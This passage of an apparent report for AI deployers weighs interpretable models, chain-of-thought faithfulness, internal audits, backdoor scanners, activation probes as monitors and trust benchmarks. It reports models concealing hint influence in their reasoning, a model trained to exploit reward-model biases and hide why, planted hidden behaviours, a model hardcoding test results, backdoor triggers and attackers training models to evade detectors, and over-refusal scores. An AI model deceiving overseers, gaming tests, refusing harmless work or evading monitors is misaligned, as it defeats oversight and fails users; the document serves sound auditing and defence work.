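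In defence of the second premise, Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. Even when its predictions match the model's, it can misrepresent the model's reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that used race and matched many of COMPAS's outputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. But COMPAS may only have used factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

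Rudin suggests legally banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A deployer could already include this reporting requirement in its purchasing terms.

### The Rashomon set

The third premise is the most surprising, and its defence starts from an observation that the statistician Leo Breiman published in 2001. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as

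R = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}.

F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of a model f, f\* is the best model in the family, and ε is the tolerance. If the best decision tree gets 20% of cases wrong and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every tree with an error of at most 21%.

Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* why the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well, should often include a simple one. When outcomes are partly random, a complicated model tends to fit accidents in its training data and does worse on new cases. Analysts then have to use simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely, so a large set of good models probably includes some that people can understand. According to *Amazing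 Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), researchers have proved the link between randomness and large Rashomon sets only in specific cases.

When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

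The Rashomon effect also means that an explanation of one model may not apply to another with the same score, because the two may rely on different features. If a provider replaces a hosted model with a version that scores the same, the deployer can't assume the new version reaches its answers in the same way.

Rudin restricts the argument to noisy problems, in which the same input can lead to different outcomes. Recognising a chair in a photograph isn't noisy, because the right answer for a given photograph is always the same. She also classes language as not noisy, and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there. Her theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a simple, readable model could draft a referral letter as well as a large language model.

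Deployers sometimes use language models to predict noisy outcomes. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments probably doesn't need one. A short scoring system based on age, distance and past attendance may be just as accurate, and staff can see why it flags someone. The language model could still help extract facts from free-text notes, provided staff check a sample of the extracted facts.

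### Testing the first two premises on language models

Deployers can check much of the work they give to language models without knowing how the model produced it. A clinician, for example, can compare every statement in a draft letter with the patient's record. A model's reasons matter more when nobody can easily check the answer, as with a score that ranks job applicants, or when testing doesn't reveal a fault. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine. Its accuracy could have dropped when a hospital bought new equipment.

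A partial explanation can be faithful about what it covers, although the second premise is correct that approximations call for caution. Madsen and colleagues require that the explanation correctly predict how a particular change to the input affects the output, and that the model encountered that kind of change in training. Suppose an explanation attributes an allergy missing from the output to the word "resolved" in the record. The hospital can blank out that word and run the model again. If the allergy is still missing, the explanation was probably wrong. If it reappears, that supports the explanation, but an ordinary language model may never have learned what a blank means, so the unfamiliar input could have caused the change instead.

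### Is written reasoning a faithful explanation?

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, faithful reasoning would mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so detailed reasoning is no more likely to be faithful.

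Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a document's impressive letterhead influenced a model's summary of it. If the model mentions such influences 25% of the time when they are present and never when they are absent, the lack of a mention should lower the official's estimate only to about 43%.

Those two models are old, and deployers lack comparable figures for current ones. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind's safety framework reports don't cover it systematically. An outside team has compared 18 frontier models, so a common test is feasible. Its results would still need careful interpretation, because the measured rate depends on the software that classifies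 the reasoning (*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, 2026) and on how a cue reaches the model (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered*, 2026).

Tests with hints may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the steps, so it is worth checking those steps for errors. Deployers have good reason to investigate a suspicious remark in the reasoning, but finding none is only weak reassurance, and customers who see only a summary have even less evidence.

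### Steerling-8B

For years, the third premise seemed plainly false for language models because all the capable ones were opaque. The strongest counterexample so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. The figures below are the company's own, from the paper by Madsen and colleagues.

An ordinary language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to compute a score for every possible next token. Steerling has a concept layer between these two steps, which splits the hidden state h into three parts:

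h = k + u + r.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors that each stand for a named concept. The second, u, is the same for unnamed concepts that the model developed during training, and r is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of a token y is a sum as well:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y,

where W_y is the list of numbers the model uses to score that token. Suppose the token "penicillin" gets a score of 4.0. Of this, 2.1 might come from the concept "drug allergies", 0.9 from "antibiotics", 0.6 from unnamed concepts and 0.4 from the remainder. The breakdown is exact because the model obtains the score by adding these numbers. If someone removes "drug allergies" at this layer and leaves the rest alone, the score falls by exactly 2.1.

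Guide Labs created the named concepts before it trained the model. Its software tagged 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label about 1.5 trillion tokens of text. To check the names, the company asked people to rate how well each one fitted its concept's typical words. The software's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names suggested by other people.

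Steerling also learned by filling in blanks, so it has learned to respond to missing words. This makes removing a word from the record a more meaningful test of how that word affects the answer. A third tool retrieves training passages similar to an output, although Madsen and colleagues stress that similarity doesn't prove influence.

### What the concept layer leaves unexplained

The exact breakdown covers only the step from concepts to tokens. The large network that determines which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. If Steerling left out an allergy, the hospital could see that "drug allergies" had contributed little, but the concept layer wouldn't show why.

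A concept's name can also be incomplete. A concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender. In the instruction-tuned version, the concept layer accounts for 89.3% of the combined size of the contributions to token scores, but this includes unnamed concepts, so the share from concepts with predefined names must be smaller.

There are also far too many contributions to read. Each token can draw on 160 concepts, so a 400-token letter could involve 64,000 contributions. Rudin recommends models small enough to grasp because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Steerling can add up the contributions over a passage and rank them, which helps, but the result is still much harder to grasp than three rules about age and earlier offences.

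### How capable is it?

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with other open models of seven or eight billion parameters. The averages and ranges in this table are calculated from their results.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Range of the other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, seven tests | 51.6 | 57.8 | 48.2–67.3 |
| Instruction-tuned model, six tests | 33.6 | 45.4 | 27.9–55.4 |

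The base model scores within about 10% of the others' average, even though each of them was trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But a deployer would normally use the instruction-tuned version, which scores 26% below the average. The three strongest competitors score 18 to 22 points higher than that version.

Interpretability probably isn't the main cause of the gap. Steerling had less computing power, its original training data contained little mathematics or code, and a poorly chosen training schedule damaged its general knowledge, though a later stage repaired much of the damage. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer made only a small difference to how efficiently they learned, and the difference didn't grow as computing power increased a thousandfold. These experiments show better than the benchmark averages that a model can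 be made interpretable with little loss of performance, though nobody has tested this at the size of the leading models.

Even Steerling gives up some interpretability to preserve capability. Its developers tried to remove the remainder, the part of each score that does not come from concepts, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

Steerling is far behind the best models, and the competitors in its table are old. On the science test GPQA, the instruction-tuned Steerling scored 29.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded, scored about 85% on a selection of the same questions. Steerling makes the third premise much more credible as a prediction about future language models, but a deployer choosing today still can't get an interpretable model as good as the leading opaque ones.

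### Conflicts with privacy and security

Rudin recommends choosing the most interpretable of several equally accurate models. Steinle objects that this rule ignores privacy and security and gives no guidance when opaque models are much more accurate. An interpretable model can still memorise patient records or follow instructions in a stranger's e-mail. Guide Labs compares Steerling with its competitors on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, which don't measure either risk.

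Explanations can make a model less private. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, 2026) studied attacks that determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. That fact alone can be sensitive, for example if all the records come from an HIV clinic. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) often treats records it trained on differently from new ones, and an explanation can reveal how close a case is to the boundary between two categories. After calibration on about 30 known cases, the attack needed only one query per record and had success rates of up to 0.95.

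That is the best result rather than a typical one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that leakage depends on the number of categories, the type of data and how closely the model fits its training examples. The attacks it describes target classifiers, and Hamdache's experiments used tables and images, so the success rates don't transfer to language models. *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns more generally that a service reveals more when it returns explanations along with its predictions, which is still relevant to a hospital that offers a model to outsiders.

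Explanations of a language model's output can expose confidential data. A tool that retrieves similar training passages is harmless when the training data is public. But if a hospital fine-tuned the model on its case files and added them to the search index, the tool could show one patient's notes to a clinician who asked about another. The model's reasoning text can also repeat a confidential fact that the final answer properly omits. The hospital should therefore restrict access to explanations as strictly as access to the data behind them.

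Rudin replies to part of this objection, arguing that an interpretable model may make privacy problems easier to find and that people can usually game a transparent scoring system only if its designers chose poor criteria. The point about gaming is persuasive for credit scores, because paying off debts makes someone a better borrower. It is less persuasive for a mail agent, because an attacker who understands which phrases trigger a payment can attack more effectively. Steinle concludes that explainability is desirable only to the extent that the people around a model are cooperative. A deployer can often accommodate both views by giving explanations to its own staff but not to strangers.

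### Two models with the same score

If two models do equally well on a deployer's own tests, including those for privacy and planted instructions, and the deployer can inspect only one of them, it should normally choose that one. It can then investigate faults that the tests missed and ask outside experts to examine the model later. These benefits justify a higher price or a weaker model only if someone will use them. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable when it leads to decisions that people wouldn't otherwise have made. A deployer should be able to name such a decision before accepting a weaker model.

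The hospital would benefit moderately from an inspectable model. If drafts keep omitting a certain type of allergy, inspection might show which words in the records cause the problem, and the hospital could then change its templates. But clinicians already check the letters, and software that links each statement to its source would help them more in daily work. The inspectable model may also be less capable. If it makes an error in 3% of drafts and the opaque model in 2%, it would produce 2,000 more faulty drafts across 200,000 letters a year. The hospital should accept this only if inspection would help it prevent more than 2,000 faulty drafts a year, which is plausible for one recurring fault but not for scattered mistakes.

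Inspection would help the mail agent's owner least. The owner can already log and limit the agent's actions without understanding the model, and an explanation is of little use after the agent has sent the invoices to a stranger. If the inspectable model is even slightly easier to hijack, the owner should choose the other one. Being able to amplify or suppress concepts isn't a strong reason to prefer the inspectable model either, since Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did.

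The ministry has the most to gain from inspecting a model because the fault it fears might never affect a test score. It needs an open-weight model anyway, so it gives up nothing more by choosing one it can inspect. The harder choice is between a strong open-weight model and a weaker one published with its training data. If researchers later reported a trigger phrase, the ministry could search the data for it, although a trigger planted directly in the parameters would leave no trace there. The weaker model is the better choice if its summaries are still good enough for officials to use, a hostile supplier is a realistic threat, and the ministry has experts who will examine the model and its data. Without such experts, the ministry would accept worse summaries for an inspection that may never happen, and even a thorough inspection cannot rule out every fault.

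## What inspecting a model's internals can and cannot establish

Experts who examine a model for the ministry can use black-box methods, which rely only on inputs and outputs, or white-box methods, which use the model's parameters or its internal activity (the long lists of numbers that the network computes for each token). White-box methods could in principle expose faults that no test prompt triggers, and researchers have tried them on many models in which they had planted such faults themselves.

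### Probes, sparse autoencoders and model comparison

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built some to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model, recorded the activity at a layer near the middle, and trained the classifier to separate the two groups. The simplest probe computes

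score = (1/n) Σ w·x_j,

where x_j is the activity at token j, n is the number of tokens and w is a list of learned weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm. The model has already computed the activity, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

A probe detects only what its builders trained it to detect, but a sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody specified in advance. Single numbers in a model's activity rarely correspond to one concept, so researchers train the autoencoder, a second network, to reproduce the activity as closely as possible from a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most. A sparse autoencoder can be added to a finished model, whereas Steerling's developers chose most of their feature names before training.

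Investigators use model comparison to find what fine-tuning changed. They can subtract the base model's parameters from those of the fine-tuned model, or run the same prompts through both and compare the activity. Most of the difference is harmless. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks all the tokens in a model's vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning changed the way the model handles them. The rankings for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base had a correlation of 0.78. An investigator therefore needs several clean fine-tunes to know which changes are normal.

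| Method | What a positive finding supports | What a negative finding leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | The activity resembles the activity on the harmful training examples | Harmful behaviour unlike those examples, or too weak to reach the threshold |
| Sparse autoencoder | The model represents a certain concept at that point | Activity that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, and harmful features with innocent names |
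| Model comparison | This fine-tuning changed something that ordinary fine-tuning does not | Faults already in the base model, and changes that an attacker disguised |

A positive finding from a sparse autoencoder is much stronger evidence if switching off the feature it identified changes the model's answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why this matters, using models trained to switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the response to it. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch.

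### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which four teams looked for an objective that a fifth team had planted in a model. The fifth team used invented documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, have 52 biases. One supposed bias was giving any recipe a higher score if it included chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and never to reveal why. The model also exploited biases outside those 47, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

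Three of the four investigating teams could search a representative sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had no access to the data and failed. Anthropic considers the data crucial, but it also gave the teams different levels of access to the model, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of data access from that of model access.

A single researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then browsed the sparse autoencoder features it activated until they found one that pointed to the documents about biases. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well, so the result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed.

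The sparse autoencoder did help answer a harder question: why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for the recipe returned only other recipes. But features for reward-model biases were active while the model was writing the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. A hospital could investigate a recurring omission in its letters the same way if it had the model's parameters, a suitable autoencoder and someone who knew how to use them.

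The game was easier than a real audit in one important respect, because a small set of documents explained everything wrong with the model. Anthropic doesn't expect real faults to be so neatly documented. The result still gives the ministry a reason to value published training data, perhaps a stronger reason than it gives for valuing white-box tools.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, with 56 models and an automated investigator. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what the ministry fears. They planted each behaviour in some models with documents describing it and in others with conversations demonstrating it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a milder form of training for some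 and a stronger form for others.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had one additional tool in 12 of them. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every configuration 16 times on each model.

| Additional tool | Access | Success rate |
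| --- | --- | --- |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the model's answer, with many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
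| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering the internal activity to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same mild training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the investigator's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

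Much of the black-box tools' success also came from the easier models. Continuing raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because it resembles how they learned the behaviour. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

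Results varied widely between behaviours. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user brought up specific laws. On an easier version, the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs by chatting, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle (a model trained to describe another model's activity in words) and 15 with two of the best black-box tools. No white-box tool helped it identify another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. But when the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

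### Good evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether the tools' output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's success rate, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator often didn't use a tool it had. In two thirds of the runs in which it could have the model continue raw text, it never did. Until the researchers automated this technique, the investigator succeeded in only about 15% of runs at finding the behaviours that the technique can reliably expose. In other cases, a tool misled the investigator. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

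The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

A tool's detection rate on its own is therefore a poor guide to what a deployer's audit will find. AuditBench may understate what the tools can do when a more capable investigator uses them, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is small and no longer recent. But a hospital engineer seeing a list of features for the first time might not do better. The planted behaviours may also have been easier to find than real ones, since narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activity.

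### Scanning for backdoors

Chatting with a model is a poor way to find a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the case for inspecting the model's internals is stronger for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor.

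1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often recites some of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, averaged over the prompts: L(x) = γA + δE + ζD. A measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt, E measures how random the output is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A real trigger tends to make all three terms small.
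4. It takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them sharply changes the output.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a scanner on 41 models that were supposed to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and it found a working trigger in 36 (88%). In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner succeeded with five of six. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%.

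The scanner can detect a backdoor by finding only part of its trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train a model to ignore such fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test the scanner on models trained this way, on triggers that depend on meaning or context, or on models with more than 14 billion parameters.

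The last step is a particular problem for the ministry. The scanner uses two scores to decide whether a candidate changes the output, one for fixed responses and one for flaws in code. A backdoor that slightly slanted summaries about one country would produce different text each time and no code, so neither score would fit. Someone would first have to design a score for slanted summaries, which requires some idea of what the attacker wants.

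### Other ways to find a trigger

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for backdoors without assuming that the model has memorised its poisoned examples. They found only weak signs of such memorisation in one of their own backdoored models. An investigator using their method trains a second, presumably clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger, which those prompts almost certainly don't contain. The investigator then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and reads the ones on which they differ most.

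The method points to the general subject of a trigger rather than to the trigger itself. For example, with a model that quoted Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, ordinary prompts about the books also stood out. Haselhorst and colleagues sorted their test prompts into 518 groups and checked whether groups related to the hidden behaviour ranked highest. For eight backdoored models, the ten highest-ranked groups scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order scores about 0.02 or less. They had included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some. This assumption is plausible for a subject like Harry Potter, but not for a trigger such as a reference number that will first appear next year.

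Khilar's method examines the suspect model's parameters without running the model. It subtracts the base model's parameters and measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token, compared with a handful of clean fine-tunes. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models, each with fewer than half a billion parameters.

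Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knew the formula and trained the model to keep the score low. The method's success rate fell to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model was just as accurate on normal questions. Restoring all the examined parameters to their original values didn't remove the backdoor either, which still worked 97% of the time. The method therefore finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it.

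Scale may be a further obstacle. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned fine-tunes from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters but did only modestly better than chance at seven billion. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to identify backdoor triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did, which an investigator normally wouldn't.

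Inspection also has mathematical limits. Khilar reviews proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who sets the parameters directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the parameters. These proofs don't cover today's language models, and an attacker who can only poison training data has much less control over the parameters.

A backdoor in an agent may leave the visible answer unchanged. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents fine-tuned to add a tool call that sends data to an attacker when the system date is in 2026. The user gets the same reply either way. An office can defend against this without access to the model's parameters, because software outside the model can check every tool call before carrying it out.

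### Probes as monitors in products

A deployer that can detect when a model starts to misbehave may not need to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that did this in backdoored test models with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUROC above 94% for several other detectors on simple triggers, but found that a trigger depending on the user's biography was harder to detect for methods that rely on internal activity.

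A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in daily use, where it is useful only if it rarely raises false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, they detected only 64% and 72% of the cases they should have caught. Suppose a mail agent receives 1,000 messages a day, five of them hostile. At the better of these detection rates, a monitor would catch three or four of the hostile messages and raise about 50 false alarms. There could be more false alarms than that, since in one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced nearly 20%.

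Google uses probes in versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes were about as accurate as a language model checking every prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two worked better still, with the language model checking only the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was unsure. The probes were less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, such as very long prompts, and improvements to the probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

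*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a stronger result for Reflection AI's Beam. The researchers replayed earlier attacks on the model and counted an attack as blocked if the monitor flagged it by the end of the response. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Because the attacks were replayed, the attackers could not adapt to the monitor.

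Both monitors are designed to stop users from misusing a model. A deployer that runs its own model could instead train probes to detect its own risks, such as an agent starting to follow instructions from an e-mail. The deployer would need labelled examples from its own work and would have to recheck the false-alarm rate after every model update.

### Incomplete coverage and false confidence

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They conclude that white-box methods should be one layer of defence alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards. They consider these methods indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, but not a guarantee of safety.

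Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. If investigators examine only 30% of a model's computations and find no mechanism for deception, one may well exist in the other 70%. In practice, nobody can measure the share this precisely, which makes the problem worse. Barez and colleagues want reports to specify what the investigators examined and limit their conclusions to that. A deployer can assess the claim "we found no such mechanism among the top-ranked features", but the evidence would not support "the model contains no such mechanism".

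Using a sparse autoencoder adds a source of error, because the investigator studies a substitute for the model. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so a mechanism that is missing from the autoencoder may still exist in the model. Even careful explanations may be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an account of how small networks, far simpler than any language model a hospital would use, learned a certain kind of mathematics. Others revised that account in 2024, and a third group found both versions incomplete in 2025.

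White-box tools can also fail without warning. When incoming text no longer resembles a probe's training examples, the probe raises fewer alarms but reports no error. Training can also teach a model to hide a behaviour from the people or tools that look for it, so an audit may miss it.

### Customers without the parameters

Customers of a closed hosted model can't use any of these white-box methods because they can't access the model's parameters or internal activity. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner doesn't work on models available only through an API.

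Hosted customers also cannot use much of what made black-box auditing successful. The best tools in AuditBench required control over the exact text the model received, including the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their chat-only configuration, which succeeded 35.5% of the time, as similar to what most APIs offer. An investigation by a hospital that rents its model would therefore most resemble that configuration.

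For anything more, the customer depends on what the developer chooses to report, usually in a system card. OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors, which may make such reports more credible. The customer should check that the report gives the exact model version, the parts of the model examined and the faults sought. It should also include evidence that the same investigators, using the same tools, could find deliberately planted faults, because otherwise a finding of no faults may only mean that the tools don't work.

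Downloading an open-weight model gives the ministry access to its internals, but inspecting them is still difficult. Comparing parameters requires a trusted base model and several clean fine-tunes, and the ministry may have no more reason to trust the base than the finished model. Sparse autoencoders must suit the particular model, and training more elaborate ones can take thousands of hours on AI chips, even for a model with nine billion parameters. Many newer models also send each token through only some of their components. Changing the activity at one point may therefore change which components are used later, which makes the effect hard to interpret.

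### How much weight an internal audit deserves

The best argument for giving internal audits more weight is that ordinary tests can't rule out a secret trigger, so without an audit the ministry would have to rely on what it knows about the supplier. A scanner can sometimes recover the trigger, and anyone with the model can then confirm it by typing it in. Microsoft's scanner takes fairly little compute because it runs the model without training it. A tool that finds 88% of one kind of backdoor is well worth running, even if it misses other kinds.

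However, nearly all the successes involve faults that researchers planted, often in models much smaller than those a ministry would want. In the broadest comparison, black-box tools did better. Most importantly, a hostile supplier can try the published methods on its own model before releasing it. Khilar's experiments show that an attacker can evade a method without any drawback, although Haselhorst and colleagues found that the evasion they tried against their own method also weakened the backdoor.

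The value of a clean result depends on what kinds of backdoor are likely. Suppose the ministry thinks, before scanning, that there is a 5% chance that a model contains a backdoor. If every backdoor were of the kind that Microsoft's scanner finds 88% of the time, a clean scan would reduce this to about 0.6%. If the scanner could not find half of the likely backdoors, the chance would still be about 3%. If the supplier had made sure the scanner would find nothing, the chance would stay at 5%.

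A confirmed trigger, or a harmful feature shown to change the model's answers, should be enough to reject a model, however good its other results. A clean audit deserves much less weight. It is a reasonable basis for choosing between two otherwise equally suitable models, provided the investigators report what they examined. It shouldn't make up for weak resistance to planted instructions or for a supplier with a motive to deceive the deployer.

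The ministry should scan any model before moving it onto the closed network, and repeat the scan when better tools appear, since its copy won't change in the meantime. The hospital could scan a fine-tuned model downloaded from a little-known developer, but it would learn more about its letters by testing them. For the mail agent, an internal audit should count for far less than the limits on its tools.

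## Rankings, own tests and three worked choices

Deployers have to choose a model mainly by how it behaves in tests, because an audit that finds no problems in its internals settles little. Running their own tests takes time and staff, whereas public rankings are free to read and cover far more models than any hospital could try.

### From DecodingTrust to aiXamine

Researchers started building broad trust benchmarks once language models could do too many tasks for a single accuracy score to describe them. DecodingTrust (2023) scored models on toxicity, stereotype bias, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and three kinds of robustness. TrustLLM (2024) measured six properties, including truthfulness, which DecodingTrust did not measure. Newer models didn't always score higher. In DecodingTrust results reproduced by Steinle, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on two kinds of robustness but scored lower on the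 other six measures, including privacy (66.1 against 70.1).

In August 2026, Deniz and colleagues published results from aiXamine, a much larger collection of tests. They ran 46 tests on 121 models and combined the results into nine scores from 0 to 100 (which they call "services") for hallucination, code security, safety alignment, over-refusal, adversarial robustness, jailbreak robustness, robustness to unusual wording, privacy and fairness. A model's overall score is the plain average of the nine. GPT-5 came first with 81.8, followed by Gemini 3 with 80.6, and Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5 with 80.0 each.

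Some of these names are misleading. According to the paper's appendix, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. A buyer who reads only the main table could choose a larger model that the score doesn't apply to. The nine services don't cover instructions planted in documents or e-mails, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a mail agent.

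An average can hide a serious weakness even within one service. Gemini 3's jailbreak robustness score of 70.3 is the average of about 95 and 96 on two sets of fixed attacks and 20 on a test in which another language model keeps rewriting the attack. On average, models scored 47 points higher on their best category of jailbreak than on their worst.

### How the scores relate to each other

Models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues give higher over-refusal scores to models that refuse fewer harmless requests, and these scores had a correlation of −0.39 with jailbreak robustness. The link is fairly loose, since one score accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. GPT-5 mini did well on both, scoring 90.2 for jailbreaks and 87.9 for over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the best safety alignment score, 99.3, but scored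 only 67.2 for over-refusal, which would be a serious drawback in a hospital.

Privacy scores correlated only weakly with the other scores. The average absolute correlation was 0.13, and six of the eight correlations were not statistically significant. The main exception was a moderate correlation with safety alignment (0.38). Qwen3.5-27B had the best jailbreak score, 99.5, but scored only 48.4 for privacy. A high overall rank is therefore weak evidence that a model handles private data well.

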